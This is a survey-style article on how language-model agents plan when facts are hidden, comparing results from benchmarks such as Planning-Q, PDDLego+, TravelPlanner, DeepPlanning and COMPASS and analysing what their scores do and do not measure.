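The planner may also not know a rule. Suppose the orange block is too heavy for the hand to lift, and the prompt leaves this out. Looking at the blocks would not reveal it, and neither would updating the belief state, because every state in it assumes the same rules. The planner would have to track possible rules as well as possible states, and test the rules by acting. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that earlier language model agents typically dealt with hidden facts but assumed that the rules were known or fixed.

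An agent may not be able to tell which of these it is facing. If the rover's gripper closes on nothing, the object may have moved since its position was last recorded, or the gripper may be unable to hold it. Each possibility calls for a different next step.

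## What happens when facts are hidden from a classical planning problem?

Researchers have hidden facts from planning problems in two ways. Some give the model an incomplete problem and have it choose the question whose answer would complete it. Others put the model in a small simulated building, where it learns about each room by visiting it. Two of the three main studies also ran the same problems with the missing facts supplied.

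### Choosing the right question

Li and colleagues used the first method in Planning-Q, the planning part of QuestBench. It has 7,500 Blocksworld problems with four to seven blocks, each with an incomplete initial state. The model receives the PDDL rules, the known facts, the goal and a list of 25 to 64 yes-or-no questions, each about a single fact. It must pick a question whose answer would determine the shortest plan. In some problems the missing facts don't affect the shortest plan, and the right choice is "No questions needed".

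The four-block problem with yellow out of sight would fit this format. Its shortest plan depends on whether yellow is on orange or on the table, so "Is yellow on orange?" is a correct question. "Is yellow on the table?" and "Is orange clear?" are also correct, because their answers reveal where yellow is. If the goal were to have red on yellow, the shortest plan would be the same in both cases (unstack red from blue, stack red on yellow), and the model would not need to ask anything.

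Li's group found the correct questions with a search program. Working backwards from one of six hand-written goals, the program finds descriptions of the initial state that are incomplete but still determine a single shortest plan. It then deletes one more fact and lists every physically possible state that fits the rest. Call this set F, and let Ψ(s) be the shortest plan from state s. A question about fact x is correct if there are two different plans, τ₁ and τ₂, such that:

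Ψ(s) = τ₁ for every s in F where x is true

Ψ(s) = τ₂ for every s in F where x is false

If Ψ(s) is the same throughout F, no question is needed. The program keeps only problems with at most two different shortest plans.

Every Blocksworld state can reach the goal, so Li and colleagues reasoned that a model looking for just any plan would not need to ask anything, and they made the shortest plan the target. The hidden yellow block is a counterexample, because no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases. The printed prompt also specifies only an "unambiguous plan", not the shortest one, so a model may have lost points for applying a different standard from the answer key.

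Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model from early 2025, had the best score at 47.3%, and o1-preview scored 42.3%. Both did far better than chance. If s of the n options are correct, random guessing without repeats takes (n + 1)/(s + 1) guesses on average. That is 6.5 guesses for the hidden yellow block and 18.5 across the benchmark. A simple search program that looked up to ten levels deep found the right answer 93.9% of the time.

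The models' scores barely depended on the number of blocks or the depth of search a problem needed. Some models did much worse on problems where guessing would take more tries, and Li and colleagues suspect these models were guessing or checking the options one at a time.

### Asking compared with planning

To compare asking with planning, the group restored a missing fact to each incomplete problem and had the models try to write a valid plan. The table shows the results, in percent, for prompts that told the models to reason step by step. The last column covers only problems where the model solved at least one of the completed versions.

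| Model | Right question | Valid plan, fact restored | Right question, if it could solve a completed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 46.2 | 53.5 | 52.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.3 | 23.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.4 | 14.1 | 35.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem helps a model ask the right question but may not be enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case, since it solved twice as many problems with all the facts given as it found the right question for.

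But finding the question also takes more planning, because the model has to work out the shortest plan for each possible answer and see that the two differ. If Claude had a 69.5% chance of getting each plan right, independently, it would get both right only 48% of the time. The filter in the last column does not remove this difficulty, because it keeps problems where the model could solve only one of the two cases. It also accepts any valid plan, while the question depends on the shortest. Some of the gap therefore comes from planning errors, but the experiment does not measure how much.

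### Answering "not sure"

In another test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models answer with either a plan or "not sure". "Not sure" was the correct answer for 41.8% of the problems, but GPT-4o gave it 0.7% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%. Li and colleagues think the problems were too hard for the models to recognise their own uncertainty, so the models guessed. They also cite earlier evidence that training on human ratings makes models overconfident.

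Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. When the models had to choose a question, the prompt included a warning that details of the initial state might be missing. The "not sure" prompt, as printed, has no such warning. It presents the problem in PDDL, where unlisted facts are false by convention, so a model that followed the convention would have written a plan. With four worked examples in the prompt, Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of incomplete problems it caught with how often its "not sure" was right, rose from 10.8 to 31.5. Labelling problems at random would still have scored higher, at 41.8.

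Later models seem better at noticing that something is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave logic problems to models including GPT-5 and asked how many more facts they needed. The models judged only 0.6% of the incomplete problems to be complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and telling them the true number only slightly improved their choice of facts. In *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models sort reports of patient safety events, the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked roughly one question per case when a fact was missing, but weaker models often asked none. Neither study includes planning problems, so they don't show whether later models would improve on the Planning-Q scores, which come from models of 2024 and early 2025.

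### Extending a description room by room

A model in a simulated building can look around for missing facts, but a classical planner needs a complete problem file before it can start, and a model that has seen only one room cannot write one. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents PDDLego+, a method that avoids this problem by planning one short stretch at a time.

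The language model writes a PDDL domain file and a problem file that cover only what the agent has seen, with a goal the agent can reach now, such as entering an unvisited room. The planner Fast Downward computes a plan, the simulator carries it out, and the model adds the new observations to the files. If the planner cannot use the files or the simulator rejects an action, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct the files. An earlier version, *PDDLEGO* (2024), needed a ready-made domain file and could not correct mistakes.

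Gong and colleagues print a run in which OpenAI's o3-mini looks for a coin.

| What the agent sees | Goal | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, closed patio door to the south, closed plain door to the west | "patio" | open south door, move south | arrives in a backyard |
| driveway to the south, street to the east, another closed door to the west | driveway | open south door, move south | error: no door to open |
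| the same | driveway | move south | arrives in the driveway, a dead end |
| backyard to the north | street | move north, move east | arrives in the street |
| closed sliding door to the north | the room behind it | open north door, move north | finds the coin in a supermarket |

The model named the first unseen room after its door, which did no harm because the next observation corrected the name. The second mistake was in the rules of its domain file, which assumed that a door separated every pair of neighbouring rooms. After the error, the model added facts recording whether a door exists.

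The table below gives the percentage of successful runs out of 100 for each model and method. The household task comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which the agent may have to find an object, heat, cool, clean or slice it, and put it somewhere.

| Model | Coin, planning directly | Coin, PDDLego+ | Household, planning directly | Household, PDDLego+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | 5 | 38 |
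| DeepSeek R1 | 55 | 41 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 48 | 5 | 7 |

PDDLego+ helped o3-mini a great deal, and o3-mini's score on the coin task stayed between 85% and 90% as the building grew from 3 rooms to 11. The other two models did worse on the coin task with PDDLego+ than without it. Most of GPT-4.1's failed runs ended with a planner error it could not fix, so it struggled with writing PDDL rather than with exploring.

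o3-mini also had trouble recording what the agent had seen. In a sample of its unresolved errors on the household task, some problem files contained objects the agent had not observed, such as a wine bottle in a cabinet. Others left out rooms the agent had already visited, because the model rewrote the file instead of adding to it. Some of these runs ended after the agent had rediscovered the same area several times.

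The researchers also supplied much of the strategy. For the coin task, they prompted the model to keep exploring and always head for an unvisited room, and they included a template for the goal. A prompt with less guidance lowered o3-mini's score from 86% to 68% on the coin task and from 38% to 7% on the household task. The simulators' error messages were often just "Nothing happens", so the researchers wrote more helpful ones by hand, such as "You can't slice without a knife."

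### Cautious and bold agents

PDDLego+ plans only as far as the agent can see. An agent could instead guess the hidden facts and plan all the way to the goal. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a navigation task and a household task, with 100 problems each. They call the first kind of agent conservative and the second aggressive.

In the navigation task, the agent has to fetch a coin in a nine-room building. It knows which room the coin is in but none of the connections between rooms. The cautious agent relies only on facts it has been given or has observed, so it moves into a neighbouring room, reads what is there and plans again. The bold agent invents the missing connections, writes a complete plan to the coin and replans when the simulator rejects a move. In some runs, the bold agent also received ten statistics about the buildings, such as that room 3 lay immediately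 west of room 8 in 83% of cases.

The table gives averages over three models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, when each wrote its plans directly. An attempt fails if it ends in a rejected action or otherwise misses the goal, and a call is one request to the model.

| Agent | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, all connections given | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
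| Cautious, connections hidden | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold, connections hidden | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bold, hidden, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Bold at first, then cautious, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The first row is the control group. These agents still reached the coin when the connections were hidden, but the cautious agent used more than four times as many calls. Most of those calls were unavoidable, because the agent can only learn a room's exits by entering it, and the shortest route averaged about three moves. Cautious agents needed 3.1 calls when the coin was two moves away and 6.6 when it was five or six moves away.

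The equal success rates should be interpreted with caution, however, because the control group had only one attempt. When connections were hidden, an agent had one more attempt than the number of missing connections, which was 8 to 11 per problem. The cautious version of DeepSeek-Flash that wrote PDDL solved 69% of the problems when it had every fact, but 99% when the connections were hidden. It often failed to update its position in the problem file, which ended the run in the control group but used up only one attempt when connections were hidden.

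Without statistics, acting boldly saved few calls and caused many failures. With them, the bold agent used about 40% fewer calls than the cautious one. The cautious agent never received the statistics, because Huang and colleagues count any use of them as committing to an unobserved fact. The 40% reduction therefore reflects both better information and a bolder strategy. A cautious agent might also have saved some calls if it had used the statistics only to choose which room to explore first.

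In the household task, the agent has to move an object between rooms without knowing how the five rooms connect or what is in them. It gets no statistics but can use common sense, such as that slippers are more likely to be in a bedroom than a dining room. Both kinds of agent solved nearly every problem when they wrote plans directly, and the bold ones used about a third fewer calls with DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen. Gemini attempted only ten problems per method, for budget reasons. Agents that wrote PDDL did much worse, solving 63–75% of problems with DeepSeek-Flash and 26–30% with Qwen. This task had no control group, so we cannot separate the effect of the hidden facts from the models' difficulty with PDDL.

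### Probabilities treated as facts

Huang and colleagues also looked at what the bold agents wrote in their PDDL files. The files included unobserved connections from the list of statistics much more often when the models had the list, and they included the more likely ones most often. The models were treating the probabilities almost as facts.

A PDDL file either includes a connection or omits it, with no way to write that it is 83% likely, so there is little choice but to assume the likeliest layout. That is also sensible when a wrong guess does little harm, but the risk grows along a route. If three connections are each 83% likely and independent, all three exist only 57% of the time, yet the finished plan looks as certain as one based on observation.

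The evidence of a mistake is clearer in the control group, where the prompt already listed every connection and statistics about other buildings were useless. Adding the statistics lowered the success rate of the bold PDDL-writing agent from 100% to 94% with DeepSeek-Flash and from 98% to 91% with Gemini 3 Flash, mostly because the agent contradicted connections it had been given. When the connections were hidden, Gemini sometimes wrote down a likely connection even after observing that it did not exist. The prompt may have encouraged this by presenting the statistics under the heading "Common Sense Knowledge".

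The statistics were also perfectly accurate, since the researchers calculated them from the same 100 problems they used for the test. Relying on them helped on average. The researchers warn that unreliable statistics could do serious harm, but they did not test this.

### The limits of a nine-room building

Small simulations let researchers change one thing at a time, as with the control group in the navigation task. But nearly every agent that wrote its plans directly found the coin, so the success rate cannot distinguish a good explorer from a poor one. Huang and colleagues also ran ordinary programs on the same problems. One that always walked to the nearest unvisited room found the coin every time. Another, which chose its moves at random, weighted by the connection statistics, also found it every time but took 63 actions on average, compared with about four for the shortest plan.

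The instructions also largely determined when the models gathered information. The cautious agents had instructions to assume nothing, and the bold agents had instructions to infer whatever was missing. In one variant, the models could choose between the two approaches. With statistics, they behaved almost exactly like the bold agent, averaging 1.4 failed attempts and 2.5 calls. Without statistics, they made about half as many failed attempts as the bold agent, with about the same number of calls. The models therefore adjusted to the information they had, at least when the prompt mentioned that some might be missing.

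Mistakes are almost free in both simulations. In the navigation task, a rejected move leaves the agent where it was and tells it that the connection does not exist, so a bold agent's failure is also a way of looking. Gong and colleagues go further and undo the whole plan after an error. The balance between caution and boldness depends on this. Suppose each call costs c and each failed attempt costs an extra f. Going by the averages in the table, the cautious agent is cheaper than the bold agent with statistics when

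4.4c + 0.04f < 2.5c + 1.5f

which is true when f is more than about 1.3c. Without statistics, the threshold is only about 0.2c. A bold agent is therefore worth using when a failed action costs about as much as one more request to the model, as it might when clicking the wrong link on a website. Huang and colleagues recommend caution for work such as automating a laboratory protocol, where a failed step can ruin a sample, but neither simulation contains a mistake that the agent cannot take back.

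## How do models plan when they must look up the facts themselves?

In travel and shopping benchmarks, the agent has much more to find out than in a nine-room building. It works with databases of hundreds to millions of records and has to decide what to look up before it can write a plan. It can fail because it never found a fact or because it used its facts badly. TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, runs the same task with and without the search, which helps to tell these causes apart.

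### One trip, tested two ways

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests. Each gives a departure city, a destination, dates and a budget, and harder ones add wishes such as a type of cuisine or no flights. A three-day trip visits one city. For trips of five or seven days, the request names only a state, and the agent has to choose two or three cities in it. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, and the researchers then used the plan's cost to reset the budget so that it would not be too generous.

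Six tools search a fixed database of nearly four million records, almost all of them flights. A program checks the finished plan against eight commonsense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, and against the requirements in the request. A plan passes only if it meets all of these rules and requirements.

In the two-stage mode, the agent has up to 30 steps to search, saves what it needs in a notebook and then writes the plan. In the sole-planning mode, the agent has no tools, and the prompt contains the details it needs. GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when it had to search and 4.4% when the prompt supplied the facts. The table shows the percentage of plans that met selected rules on the easiest requests.

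| Rule | Agent searches | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the plan exists in the database | 37.4 | 76.4 |
| No important detail is missing | 53.4 | 94.5 |
| The route between cities is reasonable | 44.5 | 99.4 |
| The trip stays within budget | 10.1 | 37.4 |
| Each hotel stay meets the hotel's minimum | 46.8 | 37.4 |
| All rules and wishes | 1.1 | 8.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo searched too little. For seven-day trips, its notebook held an average of 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 distance searches, while the reference plans needed four of each. It then left details out of the plan or made them up, which explains the low scores in the first two rows.

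### What the gap measures

The sole-planning mode removes more than the search. The researchers took its destination cities from the students' plans, so the model no longer had to choose them. Choosing cities that connect well is part of planning, and this help probably explains much of the rise from 44.5% to 99.4% for reasonable routes. Dividing 0.6 by 4.4, which gives about 14%, therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4-Turbo found the necessary facts.

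Some of the gap also comes from misusing the tools. In one published example, the agent kept searching for flights in the wrong year, although the database covers only 2022, and gave up after repeated empty results. It had identified the fact it needed but failed to retrieve it, which is a different weakness from not identifying a necessary fact.

Both scores are also close to zero. With all the facts in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo still failed 956 of the 1,000 requests, so a perfect search would have raised its score by less than four percentage points. In one of these failures, it gave the outward and return flights the same flight number. It met 80.6% of the individual commonsense rules, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. Independent errors would produce about the same result, since 0.806⁸ is about 18%. In this 2024 experiment, searching made the task harder, but the model failed almost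 all requests even when it only had to plan.

### Later scores in both modes

Reasoning models have raised scores on the version of the task that supplies the facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *IMAGINE* that GPT-4o scored 7% and DeepSeek R1 scored 40% on the same 1,000 requests. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whose score rose from 5.9% to 82.7%. They trained it on 4,105 new requests of the same type, then with rewards computed by TravelPlanner's own scoring code. The test requests were not in the training data, but the model was trained on exactly the rules that the test applies, so its score is weak evidence of general planning ability.

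Software around a model can have a similar effect. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a system with separate stages for retrieval, planning and refinement, with up to eight rounds of refinement. Using GPT-4o, the system passed 91.1% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests.

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) tests a method that splits a request's constraints among several coordinated decision trees. The method passed 91.67% of requests when it had to search for the facts and 94.44% when they were supplied, a difference of five requests if these figures come from the 180-request validation set. The strongest earlier method in the comparison scored about 85% with searching and about 77% without, so the design of the software now matters more than whether the system has to search.

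One reason may be that TravelPlanner makes it easy to know what to search for. Its tools closely match the parts of a plan (flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation). A program can fetch all of these for each candidate city without working out which facts matter.

### Facts that only a search reveals

Zhang and colleagues built DeepPlanning partly because they found earlier travel benchmarks too coarse. TravelPlanner organises its plans by day, while DeepPlanning's travel tasks require a schedule timed to the minute. DeepPlanning has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The agent has nine tools for travel and 15 for shopping.

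The designers start each task with a skeleton, such as two cities and a date, or a themed shopping list. They add the customer's requests, such as a flight after 7:00 or a product with a rating above 4.7. They then add obstacles that appear only in the database. An attraction may be closed on the planned day, a flight may have two seats left for a party of four, or a coupon may make a basket that is more expensive before discounts the cheapest overall.

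Unlike the kitchen simulations, DeepPlanning gives no error message when an agent overlooks one of these obstacles, so an agent that plans a visit to a closed museum submits a flawed plan.

Even a short trip depends on many facts. In one sample itinerary, a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing costs three people a total of 2,923 yuan. The plan includes ten journeys within Nanjing, and to find how long each one takes, the agent must look up the coordinates of the places and then the transport between them. On the second morning, the travellers reach the Nanjing Museum at 08:37 and wait until it opens at 09:00. An agent that had not checked the opening hours could easily have scheduled the visit for 08:37, and the plan would have failed.

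### How DeepPlanning scores a plan

For travel, the commonsense score covers eight areas, such as opening hours, costs and a feasible timetable, with 21 checks in all. Each area contributes one eighth of the score if the plan passes all its checks, and otherwise nothing. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets every request and 0 if it misses any. The composite score is the average of the two:

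composite = (commonsense + personalised) / 2

Case accuracy is stricter and counts only plans with full marks on both scores. An itinerary that meets every request but gets the total cost wrong has a composite score of (0.875 + 1) / 2, or about 94%, and a case accuracy of zero.

For shopping, the match score is the share of the correct products that are in the basket, and case accuracy requires exactly the correct basket. Having a single best solution matters most for case accuracy, because the code compares the whole basket with that solution. The travel code checks the itinerary against rules and requests instead of comparing it with a reference answer.

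### Scores in January and March 2026

In the first results, from January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best average case accuracy at 44.6%. It got 35.0% of the travel plans and 54.2% of the shopping baskets fully correct. In March, Zhang and colleagues revised several shopping tasks, corrected wrong answers in the key and added newer models. GPT-5.2's shopping score rose to 61.4%, so some correct baskets were probably marked as failures in January. The table gives selected scores from the March version, in percent.

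| Model | Travel, composite | Travel, fully correct | Shopping, match | Shopping, fully correct | Average fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 61.5 | 85.3 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0 | 88.4 | 61.4 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.1 | 22.7 | 83.7 | 51.4 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 5.9 | 86.9 | 61.6 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 42.1 | 0.4 | 59.4 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

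Claude Opus 4.6 has a slightly lower composite score on travel than GPT-5.2 but produced far more fully correct itineraries. Their commonsense scores were close (86.1% and 88.5%, respectively), but among plans that were not fully correct, GPT-5.2 passed about 6.6 of the eight areas on average and Opus 4.6 about 5.1. GPT-5.2's failed plans often had only a mistake or two, while Opus 4.6 tended to get a plan either entirely right or badly wrong. A traveller who needs a usable plan would therefore prefer Opus 4.6 despite its lower composite score.

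These models are also no longer the strongest. Opus 4.6 gained almost 39 points on travel over Opus 4.5, so models released later in 2026 could score much higher.

### Does more searching help?

GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per travel task, and models that made more calls generally scored higher, though this may be because better models both search more and plan better. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with reasoning switched on, although it made slightly fewer calls (72.9 on average instead of 79.5). GPT-5.2 tended to make its calls one after another, while its predecessor GPT-5.1 sent many at once. GPT-5.2 scored 12.7% higher but needed nearly ten times as many rounds of interaction.

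Few tool calls can also be a sign of a poor plan. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic tasks, found that Kimi K3 had the best tool efficiency of the models tested on trip planning, at 69.1%, but met most route requirements only about 6% of the time. Two Gemini models correctly judged whether a trip was feasible 97.1% of the time, but met most route requirements only 19–21% of the time.

### What went wrong in 140 failed runs

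Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, 80 from travel tasks and 60 from shopping tasks, and sorted the errors into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | facts the agent did not look up, looked up wrongly or misreported | a price of 100 yuan becomes 150 in the plan |
| Local reasoning | a single choice that breaks a request or a fact about the world | booking four people on a flight with two seats left |
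| Global optimisation | choices that do not work together | two activities overlap, or a cheaper mix of items and coupons exists |

Global optimisation errors were the most common class, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. The travel count is higher than the number of runs because a run can contain several errors. In the local class, 86 errors in travel and 21 in shopping came from breaking a constraint that the customer had not stated.

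These counts complicate the group's criticism that classical and temporal tests leave out the hard work of gathering information. DeepPlanning includes that work, yet models' most common errors on the benchmark are still failures to make all the parts of a plan fit together. PlanBench and TCP also test that skill, but they supply every fact in the prompt.

The error classes overlap, so we can't tell from the counts how many runs failed because the agent lacked a fact. An agent that never looks up the 23-minute drive to the station may write a timetable in which two activities conflict, and a reader of the plan would notice the conflict. A misreported price, however, counts as an information error even though the agent had found the right price. The counts also cover only Claude Opus 4.5, and an agent that searched less would probably make more information errors.

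*ACCORD* (2026) sorted failed runs by whether the agent had ever obtained the fact it needed before acting. The agent had not obtained it in 8 of 30 failures on ALFWorld, a household simulation, and in 11 of 30 on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In one AppWorld case, the agent had to delete a payment card from every app, but it deleted the card from one and assumed that no other app stored it. Most of the failures had other causes, though 30 failures per benchmark is a small sample.

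*LifePlanner* (2026) tests trip planning with social media data. On its harder tasks, a measure of whether agents had gathered the evidence they needed fell to 64.6%. Some agents decided too early, while others used up their tool calls on searches that could not succeed, for example by repeating a search with the wrong tag. The paper nevertheless concludes that the main bottleneck is combining many constraints over a long task.

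### The missing control

DeepPlanning has no version that supplies all the facts, so its results do not show how many failures would remain if the agent did not have to search. Such a version looks easy to add for the shopping tasks, which average only 171 database records each, few enough to fit into a prompt. Travel tasks have thousands of records each, so the designers would have to select the relevant ones, and that selection would give the model part of the answer, as it did in TravelPlanner.

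*SANA* (2026) tests agents that answer questions from very large collections of data, not agents that write plans, but its design could be adapted to planning. It can replace the planning or search stage with an idealised version while leaving the other stages unchanged. One condition removes the search tool and puts exactly the right data into the prompt. In another, the agent still has to search, but only among the right data. Comparing the two would separate the difficulty of searching from the difficulty of ignoring irrelevant results.

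### Valid plans and best plans

An agent needs much less information to write a valid plan than to write the best one. It can confirm that a hotel costs under $200 by looking up one price, but to confirm that no suitable hotel is cheaper, it has to check all of them or find a search that rules the others out.

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on planning 281 trips to American national parks. The agent searches a database of more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers for hotels and, on harder tasks, flights and hiking permits. A second model, GPT-5, plays the customer and reveals the requirements over several messages. The researchers computed every valid combination in advance so they could rank the agent's choice among them. They counted a trip as optimal if it ranked near the top, such as in the best 5% or 10%.

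The strongest models satisfied all the requirements in 70–90% of the tasks but found an optimal trip in only 20–60%, although the customer had asked for the cheapest trip or the one with the most extras. The models rarely misused the tools, with errors in at most 0.5% of calls by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and about 1.5% of calls by GPT-5.

Qin and colleagues trace the gap mainly to searching too little. They counted the different successful searches each agent made and the different offers it retrieved, and stronger models had more of both. A simple calculation suggests why this matters. If an agent sees k valid offers chosen at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 5% is

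1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 40% for 10 offers, 64% for 20 and 90% for 45. A good strategy can do better than random sampling.

In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest flight and hotel for a five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone any time in August, which leaves 27 possible departure dates. GPT-5 guessed that midweek flights would be cheaper and sampled dates in early, middle and late August. Claude Sonnet 4 searched only 5 and 12 August, gave no reason for choosing them, and then booked hotel dates that did not match the flights.

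More searching did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom made more than 30 different searches, and when it did, it found the best trips less often, perhaps because it could not process so many results or because those tasks were harder. When it could write programs that called the tools, it often made more than 30 without its success rate falling, and its share of trips in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%. A program can compare hundreds of prices without losing track, so code may help with both searching and reasoning.

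Agents also did worse when the simulated customer took more messages to reveal all the requirements. Human reviewers found invented facts in 6.1% of a sample of the customer's replies, so some failures may not be the agent's fault.

### Asking people instead of searching

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) found a much larger gap than the one in *Behavior Forest*. It ran each model twice, once with all the hidden information supplied and once when the model had to get it by asking people. It scored each model's initial plan with a loss, where lower is better. Losses ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 with the information supplied and from 0.60 to 0.98 when the models had to ask. Every model's loss more than doubled when it had to ask.

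Most of this loss came from unworkable plans rather than plans that were slightly worse than the best. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model tested, wrote an unworkable initial plan in 58% of the tasks. These scores are from before any feedback, so an agent that can correct its plan may do better.

The two experiments differ in their tasks and models as well as in the source of the facts, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, a likely reason for the contrast is that TravelPlanner's tools show the agent what kinds of facts exist. An agent that gets its facts from a person has no such list, and if it doesn't think to ask whether anyone in the group uses a wheelchair, it may never find out.
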